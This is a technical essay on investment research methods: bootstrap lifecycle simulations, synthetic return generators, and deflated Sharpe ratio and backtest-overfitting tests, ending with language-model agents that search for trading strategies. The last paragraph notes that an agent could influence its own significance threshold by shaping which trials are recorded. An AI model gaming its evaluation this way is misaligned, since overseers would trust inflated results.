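In the lifecycle data, the order of returns matters even more for bonds than for stocks. The 30-year variance ratio is 0.75 for international stocks and 2.30 for bonds. Inflation is probably the main reason, since it can persist for years and erodes the fixed payments on ordinary bonds. Over 30 years, the correlation between bond returns and inflation is −0.78, compared with −0.01 for international stocks. The annual standard deviation of international stocks is 2.4 times that of bonds, but adjusting for the variance ratios lowers the multiple to about 1.4 over 30 years.

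Anarkulova and colleagues show the effect in a simple example that omits the household model. An investor with a risk aversion of four, who cares only about the mean and variance of returns, puts 24% in bonds when they estimate risk from monthly returns. Using simulated 30-year returns instead reduces the combined share of bonds and bills to 1%, and almost all of the difference goes into international stocks.

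These long-run ratios are hard to estimate. Even if annual returns were independent, the 30-year ratio measured from 134 years of data would have a standard error of about 0.5, so a ratio of 0.6 could easily be measured in one country when the true ratio is 1. Using many countries helps, but the estimates also depend on the simulator. Anarkulova and colleagues calculate the ratios from bootstrap paths, and their ratio for bonds rises to 2.09 at ten years but only to 2.30 at 30. Ten-year blocks would tend to produce this levelling off even if the true ratio kept rising.

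### What changed with the blocks

When Anarkulova and colleagues repeated the full household simulation with average block lengths of one, five and 20 years, the best lifelong portfolio still had no bonds, and its share of domestic stocks stayed at 32% or 33%. It also had no bonds when they drew months independently.

The best bond share stays at zero, which makes the resampling method look less important than it is. The couple can't hold less than zero, so bonds could become much more attractive without changing that result, but the extra saving needed to hold them does change. With months drawn independently and no international stocks, holding 40% in bonds for life raises the savings rate needed from 10% to 12.0%, compared with 15.4% in the main simulation.

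The answer itself changes when the couple holds only stocks while working and can add bonds at 65:

| Simulator | Assets available | Best share of bonds in retirement | Savings rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year blocks | Domestic and international | 3% | 10.0% |
| Ten-year blocks | Domestic only | 30% | 9.7% |
| Independent months | Domestic only | 42% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what the couple must save to match the best all-stock portfolio with the same simulator and assets. Without international stocks, switching from independent months to ten-year blocks lowers the best share of bonds from 42% to 30%. Allowing international stocks then lowers it to 3%. The choice of assets had the larger effect, although the sizes of both effects might change if the order were reversed. Anarkulova and colleagues suggest that stock-and-bond advice may be popular because of analyses that resemble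 the last row.

The grades differ much less than the best bond shares do. In the main simulation, holding 20% in bonds during retirement raises the required savings rate from 10.0% to 10.1%, and holding 50% raises it to 10.9%. Even in the case that favours bonds most, adding the best amount lowers the required rate by only half a percentage point. A model trained on labels that recorded only the best share would treat 3% and 20% as very different answers. Recording the utility of each portfolio would show that they are almost equally good.

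The split between domestic and international stocks has the same problem. An earlier version, *Beyond the Status Quo* (2023), favoured an even mix of the two. The later version favours 33% domestic and 67% international, but in its simulation any all-stock portfolio with 11% to 55% in domestic stocks, including the even mix, needs a savings rate below 10.5%.

### One country's record or thirty-nine

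The US market did unusually well for most of its record, and an analyst who resamples only that record assumes that the luck will continue. Pooling countries reduces this bias if the sample also includes the failures. Anarkulova and colleagues include a country once it has issued long-term bonds and counts as developed, based on the share of its workers in agriculture or, later, its membership of international organizations. They keep the early records of Argentina, Chile and Czechoslovakia, which later lost developed status.

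The data also include periods when stock exchanges closed, which many datasets leave out. Japanese stocks lost 87% after inflation between 1945 and 1949, and Portuguese stocks lost 89% after the revolution of 1974. Where no black-market prices were available, the data usually record the whole loss in the first month and zero returns in the rest. German stocks therefore have one month with a 91% loss, followed by 66 months of zero returns.

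Converted to compound annual rates, the average monthly returns after inflation are:

| Asset | US record | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic stocks | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| International stocks | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Bonds | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Bills | 0.7% | −0.4% |

Over 40 years, domestic stocks multiply an investor's money by about 12 at the US rate of return and by about 6 at the pooled rate. Pooling also lowers the return on bonds, so it doesn't strengthen the case for holding them, but it does reverse the ranking of domestic and international stocks. Results simulated from the US record alone would probably have favoured domestic stocks much more.

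The pooled figures may still reflect some American luck. For every other country, international stocks include the US, which has had a large weight in world markets for much of the period. When the simulated US couple draws a block from France, its international stocks include American stocks, which are domestic for a real US couple. So although pooling removes much of the US advantage from domestic stocks, part of it returns through international stocks, which could make the 67% share too high.

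The number of country-months also overstates the evidence. The world wars and the inflation of the 1970s affected many countries at once, and investors in different countries hold nearly the same international portfolio, measured in different currencies. For a US investor, the mean return on international stocks has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points a year, even with 134 years of data. An error in that mean affects every simulated life, as it would in any simulator fitted to past returns.

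Inflation has an especially large effect on the results. Among the fifth of lifetimes with the highest inflation during retirement, the target-date fund runs out of money 63% of the time and the best portfolio 15%. In the fifth with the lowest inflation, every portfolio in the comparison (which omits bills) runs out between 1% and 6% of the time. The grade therefore depends heavily on how often the simulator produces high inflation. Someone worried about inflation could use only inflationary years, as *Neural Network Approach to Portfolio Optimization with Leverage Constraints* did by joining 1940–51 to 1968–85. This tests how portfolios would do in an inflationary future but doesn't estimate how likely that future is.

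The simulated bonds make fixed payments, but a US couple can also buy government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. These would protect the couple from much of the damage in the high-inflation lifetimes, so the case against ordinary bonds doesn't necessarily apply to inflation-linked ones.

### Asness and the option to borrow

The best-known critic of the all-stock result is Clifford Asness, co-founder of the investment firm AQR. Fortune (2024) quoted him calling the recommendation to buy whatever has risen most "finger painting". He made his main argument in 1996 in *Why Not 100% Equities*, a response to a proposal that university endowments hold only stocks. He separates how much risk an investor should take from how to take it. An investor who wants more risk than a 60/40 portfolio has can borrow money to buy more of that portfolio, which keeps the benefit of diversification. In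 his 2024 reply to the lifecycle study, also called *Why Not 100% Equities*, he adds that the argument has held up even better on data since the first paper.

Anarkulova and colleagues tested this by letting the couple borrow at 1.4 percentage points above the bill rate, the lowest rate they found at a US broker in April 2024. The best strategy was for the couple to borrow an amount equal to 55% of its wealth and still hold only stocks. A couple that borrowed the same amount to hold Asness's 60/40 portfolio would have to save 24.4% of its income instead of 10% to match that strategy.

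That comparison isn't entirely fair to Asness, because his portfolio again has no international stocks. But all stocks still do better when neither portfolio includes them. To match the best unleveraged portfolio, the leveraged 60/40 portfolio needs a savings rate of 19.1%, while domestic stocks alone need 16.3%. Borrowing barely improves on the ordinary 60/40 portfolio, which needs 19.3%.

The likely reason is the cost of borrowing. In the pooled data, bonds earned less than 1 point a year more than bills, so borrowing at 1.4 points above the bill rate to buy bonds loses money on average. When the couple can borrow at 0.37 points above the bill rate, which is closer to what large institutions pay, they borrow as much as the study allows and put 15% of the enlarged portfolio in bonds. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on who is investing, because an endowment that can borrow cheaply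 has a reason to hold bonds that a household with a brokerage account doesn't.

Asness's complaint about buying what has risen most is harder to answer with these simulations. Anarkulova and colleagues vary the blocks, the household and the cost of borrowing, but they always draw from the same returns. None of the tests covers a future in which stocks earn less than they used to. The closest one lets the couple change its portfolio based on how expensive domestic stocks are. The couple then holds 9% in bonds when dividends are less than about 2.3% of the share price, and none in more normal markets.

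### What the simulated couple cannot do

Early Retirement Now's *100% Stocks for the Long Run?* (2024), a practitioner's critique, doubted that an all-stock portfolio would reliably beat a mix with bonds. In the simulations, the best portfolio is ahead both on average and at the fifth percentile of wealth at 65, where it has $130,000 and the target-date fund has $90,000. But the couple has to keep its stocks through very large losses. During retirement, the largest fall in the portfolio's value averages 48%, compared with 40% for the target-date fund. At the 95th percentile, the target-date fund does worse, falling 89% compared with 74%.

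Anarkulova and colleagues acknowledge that real investors might sell in a panic, but their simulated couple never does. They test many other changes to the household, including different retirement ages and withdrawal rules, and the best lifelong portfolio remains all stocks. If income tends to fall when domestic stocks fall, the couple replaces some domestic stocks with international ones rather than with bonds. A correlation of 0.5 between income and domestic stocks lowers the domestic share from 33% to 18%.

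They also rely mostly on fixed portfolios. The usual methods for finding the best adaptive policy need a short list of variables that summarize the state of the market, and a bootstrap with long blocks doesn't provide one. *Risk Measures for DC Pension Plan Decumulation* handles this by finding the best policy under a parametric model and then testing it on block-bootstrap paths. *Are target date funds dinosaurs?* does the same for an adaptive investment strategy. The bootstrap test can expose a policy that works only because the parametric model treats returns as independent, but it can't reveal an error in the average return if both simulators take it from the same history.

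## Generated market data: what a larger synthetic sample can and cannot add

A bootstrap can only rearrange past returns, but a trained generator can produce any number of new ones. This is attractive because real data are scarce. Thirty years of daily returns come to about 7,500 observations, often for hundreds of stocks at once. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (Cetingoz and Lehalle, 2025) shows that extra synthetic data can't correct what the generator has learned wrongly. It also shows that the usual training methods give the least weight to the part of the market that some portfolios depend on most.

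### From random numbers to returns

A generator's neural network turns a list of random numbers into a path of returns. The most common design in finance is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator:

1. The generator turns random draws from a normal distribution into paths.
2. The discriminator receives these paths along with real ones and estimates the probability that each is real.
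3. Training adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, and adjusts the generator to make them less accurate.
4. The cycle repeats until the discriminator can barely tell the two apart.

After that, every new list of random numbers gives a new path.

Cetingoz and Lehalle built a generator for 433 large US stocks, using 3,020 days of returns from 2010 to 2021. That is too little data to learn more than 90,000 pairwise correlations separately, so they first extracted 16 factors, which are combinations of stocks that account for most of the shared movement. The largest factor is roughly the whole market. They sorted the factors into three groups with similar behaviour and trained one GAN per group on 63-day stretches. Each stock's daily return is then

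return = mean + volatility × (exposures × factor returns + stock-specific noise)

The GANs generate the factor returns. The noise is drawn independently each day from a fat-tailed distribution, and the mean, volatility and exposures come directly from the training data.

*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (Sun and Lyuu, 2022), which began as a 2018 thesis, tests whether generated paths can expose overfitted trading rules. Sun and Lyuu first searched for the best settings of a simple rule on 400 days of a random walk, where no rule can make money on average. The best setting had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 on those days and −1.02 on the next 400, and its average Sharpe ratio over 2,000 further paths was about zero. They then trained GANs on two known price processes and tested two trading rules on the generated paths. A setting passed if its Sharpe ratio was positive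 on more than 75% of paths. Depending on the rule and the process, 73 to 100 of 100 settings had the same result on the generated paths as on paths from the true process. The agreement was partly due to settings that failed on both. In one case, 28 settings passed on the true paths, and only 6 of those passed on the generated paths.

Each GAN was trained on 10,000 separate paths of the process it imitated, but real markets provide only one path. Sun and Lyuu point out that splitting ten years of a stock's history into months gives only 120 samples, even assuming every month follows the same distribution.

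### A narrow interval around the wrong mean

Cetingoz and Lehalle's first result concerns what happens when the real sample is small. Write θ for the true value of some statistic, such as the mean return, and θₙ for its value under a generator trained on n real observations. The learning error is

aₙ = θₙ − θ

They assume that it shrinks as n grows. A user who draws m synthetic observations and averages them gets an estimate that scatters around θₙ with a standard error of σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation. The chance that the estimate lands within a distance b of the truth is approximately

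Φ((aₙ + b)√m/σ) − Φ((aₙ − b)√m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the learning error is larger than b, this chance falls to zero as m grows.

In the earlier example, stocks beat cash by a true average of 6 points a year, with a standard deviation of 18. Suppose the 30 years of training data happened to average 9.3 points, one standard error too high, and the generator reproduces that mean.

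| Synthetic years drawn | Typical 95% interval from the synthetic data | Chance of an estimate within 2 points of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9 to 15.7 | 29% |
| 100 | 5.8 to 12.8 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 8.2 to 10.4 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 8.9 to 9.7 | almost 0% |

With 100 synthetic years, the interval includes the true value of 6 only because it is wide. With 10,000, it looks very precise but excludes 6 by a large margin.

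Cetingoz and Lehalle conclude that users should avoid generating too much data, and they cite the bootstrapping rule of thumb of generating about as many observations as the original sample contains. This doesn't address the cause of the 3.3-point error, and drawing fewer years only adds noise to it. In this example, the root-mean-square error falls from 4.7 points with 30 synthetic years to 3.3 with 10,000, so a larger sample slightly improves the estimate. It makes the interval worse, because the interval measures only the error from drawing a finite number of paths. A user could instead draw as many paths as convenient and report an interval that reflects the 30 real years, which is about 6.4 points on either side. One way to estimate that interval would be to retrain the generator on many resampled histories, though this would take a lot of computation.

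The 433-stock generator has this problem. An equal-weighted portfolio of the stocks earned 19.9% a year in the training data and averaged 19.9% on the generated paths. From January 2022 to May 2024, which Cetingoz and Lehalle held out for testing, it earned 6.0%. The standard error for a 2.4-year test is about 12 points, so the gap could easily be chance. But there is another reason to think 19.9% is too high, because the stocks come from the S&P 500's membership in September 2023, which builds in the same kind of hindsight as Wang's list of companies.

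Extra paths are more useful for quantities that a single history shows only once. The same portfolio's largest fall in value was 38% in training, and it ranged from about 15% to 44% across 100 generated paths. Cetingoz and Lehalle also note that mild noise can help a program trained on the data by keeping it from memorizing the exact sequence of historical returns.

### Errors in the directions with little variance

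An error in what a generator learns can barely affect one portfolio and ruin another. Suppose stocks A and B each have a volatility of 20% a year, their returns have a correlation of 0.95, and they are expected to beat cash by 7% and 5% respectively. Their returns can be split into a shared movement and a difference between them. The shared movement accounts for 97.5% of the total variance, so a generator that reproduces it well but reproduces the difference badly will still produce returns that look very like the real ones.

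Now suppose the generator learns a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.95 and gets everything else right.

| | True returns | Generated returns |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of half A, half B | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Volatility of buying A and selling the same amount of B short | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Sharpe ratio of that long-short pair | 0.32 | 0.71 |

An investor who holds both stocks would hardly notice the error, while the long-short pair appears more than twice as good as it is. Optimizing the portfolio makes matters worse. The standard mean-variance method gives each independent direction a position proportional to

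expected return in that direction / variance in that direction

The variance of the difference is five times too small in the generated data, so the optimizer takes a long-short position five times too large.

Cetingoz and Lehalle connect this to training using a known theorem about a simplified, linear generator with fewer random inputs than stocks. When such a generator minimizes a standard distance between the real and generated distributions, it reproduces the directions with the most variance and discards the rest. With one random input, the generator for A and B would keep their shared movement and remove all variation in the difference between them. The 2-point gap in expected returns would then look like a riskless profit, and a policy trained on those paths would learn to pursue it.

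Generators used in practice are nonlinear and have more inputs, so Cetingoz and Lehalle also trained a simple GAN on S&P 500 stocks and tracked its output during training. The covariance matrix of the output quickly approached the real one. But during the first half of training, minimum-variance portfolios built from the output didn't resemble those built from real returns, and they improved only slowly after that. Stopping when the covariance error levelled off would have produced a generator suited to some portfolios and useless for others.

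The 433-stock generator reduces the problem by scaling all 16 factors to the same variance before training, so that no factor dominates. The scaling helps only with the factors, which account for 59% of the variance. The generator models the other 41% as noise that is independent across stocks and days.

### A mean-reversion strategy as a test

The 433-stock generator does reasonably well by conventional measures. For the median stock, the average loss on the worst 1% of days is 6.2% in the generated data, compared with 6.8% in the training data and 6.1% in the test period. The generated correlations are closer to those of the test period than correlations from a model that gives every pair of stocks the same value, but not as close as those from a standard statistical estimate. Volatility clusters less in the generated data than in the training data.

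Cetingoz and Lehalle then ran a trading strategy on the generated paths. The strategy ranks the stocks by their return over the past few days, buys the fifth that did worst and sells short the fifth that did best, on the theory that recent moves will partly reverse. It rebalances daily and pays no trading costs. A long-only version just buys the losers. For comparison, they ran both on 100 block-bootstrap histories with 63-day blocks. The median Sharpe ratios for three lookback periods were:

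| Strategy and lookback | Training data | Bootstrap | Generator | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-only, 5 days | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Long-short, 5 days | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Long-short, 21 days | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Long-short, 61 days | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.29 | 0.58 |

The generator reproduces the long-only result, which depends mostly on the overall market, but almost none of the long-short result. The equation for stock returns suggests two reasons. If stock-specific noise is independent from day to day, a stock that falls on its own bad news has no tendency to recover, so a large part of any real reversal disappears. Each stock also has a fixed mean, so as the lookback lengthens, more of the recent winners are stocks with high means, and shorting them loses money. Both features come from assumptions that Cetingoz and Lehalle made outside the neural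 networks, so training the GANs for longer wouldn't remove them.

The bootstrap's better match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bootstrap resamples the training data in 63-day blocks and is bound to reproduce a five-day pattern in those data, whether the pattern was real or due to chance. The test period is too short to show which it was, since a Sharpe ratio measured over 2.4 years has a standard error of about 0.65. On individual 12-year paths, the generator's Sharpe ratio for the five-day strategy ranges from −0.46 to 0.83, so a training result of 0.75 would be unusual but possible even if the generator modeled the market perfectly.

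### Retraining a generator on its own output

Nobody knows the true Sharpe ratio of the strategy in the real market, but the true value within the generator's artificial market can be measured by drawing a very long sample. About 120 years of generated data bring the standard error down to 0.1. Cetingoz and Lehalle use this to test whether their method can learn a known truth from 12 years of data:

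1. Train a generator on the real data and treat its output as the true market.
2. Draw one 12-year sample from it.
3. Train a second generator, of the same design, on that sample alone.
4. Compare the strategy's Sharpe ratios under the second generator with the true ones.

They also ran the block bootstrap on the same 12-year sample.

| Long-short lookback | True value | 12-year sample | Bootstrap | Retrained generator |
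|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| 5 days | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 13 days | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 25 days | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 61 days | −0.21 | 0.06 | −0.07 | −0.61 |

At 13 days the retrained generator is almost exactly right, even though it learned from a badly misleading sample. The bootstrap stays close to that sample and so reproduces its chance errors. Cetingoz and Lehalle conclude that their design can recover patterns at short horizons and probably shouldn't be used beyond about a month. Their figures support a narrower claim, since the retrained generator has a clear advantage only for lookbacks of about 9 to 17 days. At one and five days the bootstrap is closer to the truth.

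These results all come from one 12-year sample, and another sample could give a different pattern. Repeating steps 2 and 3 many times would show whether the second generator is usually close or was close at 13 days only by chance.

Cetingoz and Lehalle present the test as a way to reject bad generators, but a bad generator can still pass it. For example, a generator that makes all returns independent from day to day would produce an artificial market with no reversals. A second copy trained on that market would also produce none, so the two would match perfectly while both were wrong about real stocks. The good result at 13 days may partly reflect this problem, because both generators are built on the assumption of independent noise.

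### One momentum rule on real and generated prices

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Realism*, also used a trading strategy to compare generators. They trained three generators on daily returns of the Shanghai Composite index from 2004 to 2024. Two were standard, an ordinary GAN and a more stable variant called WGAN-GP. The third was their own and used four penalties during training to make its output match the real data's fat tails, volatility clustering, tendency to become more volatile after falls, and correlation between volatility over short and long windows. They then applied a momentum rule that buys the index if it has risen over the past 60 days and sells it short otherwise. The figures for generated prices are averages over ten paths.

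| | Real prices | Ordinary GAN | WGAN-GP | Constrained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 33.1% | 2,467% | 2,152% | 27.8% |
| Annual volatility | 15.2% | 992% | 995% | 9.4% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.16 | 2.97 |
| Largest fall in value | 9.5% | 110% | 148% | 4.4% |

By Sharpe ratio alone, WGAN-GP is the best match, with 2.16 against 2.18 for the real data, but its volatility is about 65 times the real figure. The Sharpe ratio doesn't reflect this because an error in the scale of returns cancels out.

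The constrained generator is far more realistic, but it understates risk. On real prices, the rule lost at least 1.10% on the worst 5% of days, and the average loss on those days was 2.23%. On the constrained generator's paths, the corresponding figures are 0.91% and 0.92%, so losses on the bad days are nearly all the same size and the largest losses are missing, even though one of the penalties was meant to match the tails. A grader who relied on these paths would approve too much borrowing.

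The result on real prices also calls for some caution, because a Sharpe ratio above 2 for two decades is very high for such a simple rule. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the 60-day signal leaves out the day being traded. If it doesn't, the rule would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 even on purely random returns, and similar scores on real and generated prices would be weak evidence of the generators' quality.

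### Whether one strategy's score validates a generator for another

A strategy's score tests only the path features that affect that strategy. The 433-stock generator passes with the long-only strategy but fails with the long-short one, although both rank the same stocks the same way. A pass with one strategy is therefore evidence about another only to the extent that the two make money in the same way.

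Checking many statistics in advance helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Interpretable Allocation and Model-Predictive Rebalancing of Equity Portfolios*, Varner (2026) simulated markets of 373 US stocks using models that switch between ranges of daily returns and occasionally enter bursts of large moves. Before running any strategy, he compared the simulated markets with the real one on 22 measures, and the simulated markets passed on 21. He tested rules that choose stocks by a score, which is higher for stocks that have tended to rise faster than their exposure to the market would explain.

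The simulated markets favoured these rules because each stock keeps its own trend throughout a path. Varner had reduced the differences between stocks' trends by 40% so that they persisted about as weakly as in the real data for 2014 to 2024. The correlation between stocks' trends before 2025 and their trends afterwards was 0.10 in the simulations, but −0.12 in the real market of 2025 and 2026. The generator therefore favoured trend-based selection too much for that period, even though it matched the earlier data.

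The effect on actual results is less clear. Choosing the three highest-scoring stocks in each sector beat choosing three at random in 60% to 74% of typical simulated futures, depending on how the portfolio weighted the stocks. On real prices, the two methods did about equally well. But when the rule could choose 13 stocks regardless of sector, it beat random choices on real prices too, by a wide margin. The test on real prices covers only 20 months, so neither of its results is strong evidence.

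The same generator is probably biased against other strategies. In the real index, a large daily move tends to be followed by more large moves for at least a month, but in the simulated index most of that effect is gone within three days. A strategy that sells stocks after a volatile week would therefore avoid less risk in the simulation than in reality and get too low a grade, while a strategy that never trades would be largely unaffected.

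Random portfolios can catch some of these biases. In the deepest simulated declines, every combination of rules that Varner tested had a higher median result than the index, including those that picked stocks at random. Stock-picking skill therefore couldn't explain the advantage, and he attributes it to features that all the combinations shared, such as a limit on volatility. Comparing against random portfolios, like Wang's random swaps on real prices, removes any advantage that the market gives to every portfolio, but not one that the simulator gives only to portfolios built on past trends.

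### How newer generators are tested

Cetingoz and Lehalle reviewed 15 earlier papers on generators for financial returns and found that only five tested them on data from outside the training sample. Mueller, Zozoulenko and colleagues (2026) use a stricter procedure in *Generating Financial Time Series by Matching Random Convolutional Features*. For their daily datasets, they train the generator on eight years of returns and test it on the next eight. At each date in the test period, the generator receives the last five days of returns and produces a possible path for the next 64 days.

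The method also drops the discriminator, which can memorize the training data when there is only one history. Instead, it slides a large set of short random patterns along each path and summarizes how the best-matching pattern changes over time. Training adjusts the generator until the average summaries are the same for real and generated paths. The method regularly replaces the patterns with new random ones, so an error that doesn't show up with one set can show up with another.

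Mueller and colleagues report that this method beats several existing ones on most measures, across five artificial datasets and seven real ones covering stocks, currencies and other assets. The measures include autocorrelation, the size of extreme returns, and the extreme gains and losses of trading strategies. On the artificial datasets, they could draw 2,048 different continuations of the training path to compare the generator with the true distribution. On real data they had only one. Each dataset contains only two to four series, so the results don't show how the method would handle hundreds of stocks.

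Several of the measures use a classifier trained to tell real paths from generated ones, and rate the generator as good if the classifier is right about half the time. This can reveal unrealistic volatility or extreme moves, but it has little power to detect an error in the mean. Suppose a generator's mean return is 3.3 points a year too high, as in the example with 30 years of data. Over 64 trading days the error is 0.8 points, while the standard deviation of the return is about 9 points. If returns are normal and independent, even the best possible classifier would be right only 52% of the time. Yet in the earlier example an error of that size pushed the best portfolio almost entirely into stocks.

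## Correcting a strategy's record for the number of strategies tried

A generator can't add information to a short history, and researchers can easily get misleading results by testing many strategies on that history and reporting the best. Language-model agents make this even easier, since an agent can test dozens of strategies before its operator sees any results. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) describes a system in which language models search for trading strategies and the software records every one they test, so that it can adjust the best result for the size of the search. None of the strategies the models found passed. A strategy that Gencay planted, which traded on the next day's returns, passed every statistical test.

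### Why the best of many trials looks good

Every strategy a researcher evaluates during a search is a trial, whether or not the researcher reports it. Over five years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a trial with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The highest Sharpe ratio among 100 such trials is almost certain to be positive.

Suppose N independent trials have no skill, and their measured Sharpe ratios are normally distributed around zero with variance V. The average value of the best one is approximately

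SR₀ = √V × [(1 − c) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, e is 2.718, and c is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, 0.577. The formula relies on the largest of many normal draws approximately following a Gumbel distribution. The most likely value of the maximum, in units of √V, is Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), the level that one draw in N exceeds on average. The Gumbel distribution has a longer right tail, so its mean is higher than its most likely value by c times the gap between the two Φ⁻¹ terms.

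| Trials | Average best, in standard deviations | Average best Sharpe ratio if √V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.93 |

The expected best Sharpe ratio rises fastest over the first few trials. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 raises it by only about half. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, warn that anyone with five years of daily data should try no more than 45 versions of a strategy, because beyond that the best is likely to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 by chance. The formula gives the same limit, since the average best of 45 trials is 1.0 when the standard deviation is 0.45.

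### The probabilistic and deflated Sharpe ratios

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a reported Sharpe ratio for two things that inflate it, the number of trials and returns that aren't normally distributed. Their method builds on the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which measures how confident one can be that a strategy's true ratio exceeds some benchmark SR*:

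PSR(SR*) = Φ[(SR − SR*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per observation (per day, for daily returns) and T is the number of observations. The skewness of the returns, g₃, is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. Their kurtosis, g₄, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if the tails are fat. For a strategy with a positive Sharpe ratio, negative skewness and fat tails both increase the denominator, so the same record is weaker evidence.

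The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with the expected best of N skill-less trials as the benchmark:

DSR = PSR(SR₀)

Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials whose annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the threshold is about 1.27. The best trial has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.8 over five years, or 1,260 trading days, and its returns are normally distributed. Dividing by √252 converts the annual ratios to daily ones, 0.113 for the strategy and 0.080 for the threshold. The strategy is 4.0 standard errors above a benchmark of zero, which gives a probabilistic Sharpe ratio above 0.999. It is only 1.2 standard errors above the threshold, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.88. To reach the usual standard of 0.95, it would have needed an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.0.

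The correction for non-normal returns usually matters less. If the same strategy had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, which would mean occasional severe losses, its deflated ratio would fall from 0.88 to 0.85.

A deflated ratio of 0.88 expresses 88% confidence that the true Sharpe ratio is above the threshold of 1.27. It is easy to misread as an 88% chance that the strategy makes money. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.8 would fall short of the threshold, yet many investors would be delighted with it.

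### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the search itself. They ask whether the strategy that did best in one part of the history also tends to do well in the rest:

1. Put the returns of all N trials in a table, with a column for each trial and a row for each day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
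3. Choose half of the blocks as the in-sample data, and use the other half as the out-of-sample data. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. Find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio in sample, and rank it against the other trials out of sample, from 1 for the worst to N for the best.
5. Divide this rank by N + 1 to get the relative rank ω, and calculate λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative if the trial ranked below the median.
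6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every possible choice of blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which λ is zero or less.

If no trial has any skill and returns are independent over time, the in-sample winner is equally likely to land above or below the median, so the probability of backtest overfitting should average about 50%. In one test, Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of random prices. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which looked significant at the 1% level if one ignored the search, but the probability of backtest overfitting was 55%. They then created a real pattern by raising the returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule now had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, and the probability fell to 13%. They suggest rejecting anything above 5%, which would rule out both searches, including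 the one that found the real pattern.

Bailey and colleagues put the estimation error with 16 blocks below one percentage point. They treat the 12,870 splits as independent, although all of them reuse the same 16 blocks. Another four years of data from the same market could produce quite a different estimate.

Because the method uses ranks, it doesn't directly measure profit. If all the trials are equally good, the in-sample winner will often rank below the median, and the probability will be high even though any of them would have been worth using. If most of the trials are terrible, a mediocre strategy can rank near the top in every split, which brings the probability close to zero. For this reason, Bailey and colleagues tell researchers not to include trials that are bound to fail.

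### A search that records every trial

In Gencay's system, the language model builds each strategy from a menu of features, such as a stock's return over the past 252 days, rather than by writing code. It combines the features into a signal and picks one of several types of portfolio. None of the features uses future data. The software trades each strategy from the following day and deducts commissions, spreads, and the costs of moving the price and borrowing stocks to sell short. Every strategy passes through the same software, so the record of trials is complete for that search.

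The model receives a hint with each proposal, such as momentum or low volatility, and its strategies run on a design period. A later evaluation period stays hidden until the search is over. Gencay ran the system on two sets of assets:

- 453 large US stocks, from which the software selects the 200 most heavily traded every 21 trading days. The design period is 2017 to 2021 and the evaluation period is 2022 to 2025.
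- 39 exchange-traded funds (ETFs) covering stocks, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin. The design period is 2007 to 2016 and the evaluation period is 2017 to 2025.

Most of the searches used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and one used Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5. Gencay calculated the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting from design-period data. He used a stationary bootstrap to compute a 95% interval for each strategy's Sharpe ratio in the evaluation period, and certified the strategy if the entire interval was above zero.

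| Search | Size | Best Sharpe ratio in design period | Deflated ratio | Probability of overfitting | Sharpe ratio in evaluation period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, stocks | 100 proposals | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stocks | 100 proposals | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, stocks, five repeats | 18 trials each | – | 0.15 to 0.29 | – | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1, ETFs | 20 trials | 0.37 | – | 0.80 | −0.23 |

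The first search closely resembles the worked example. It has 102 recorded trials and a threshold of 1.21. The best strategy buys stocks that have recently done badly, taking trading volume into account. It scored 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. Over the four-year evaluation period, it returned 4.7%, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%.

The 0.01 in that row shows the weakness of ranking. The winner stayed near the top in almost every split because most of the other 101 trials lost money. But those losing trials also increased the spread of the Sharpe ratios, which raised the threshold for the deflated ratio. An agent that can influence which trials enter the record can therefore influence its own threshold.

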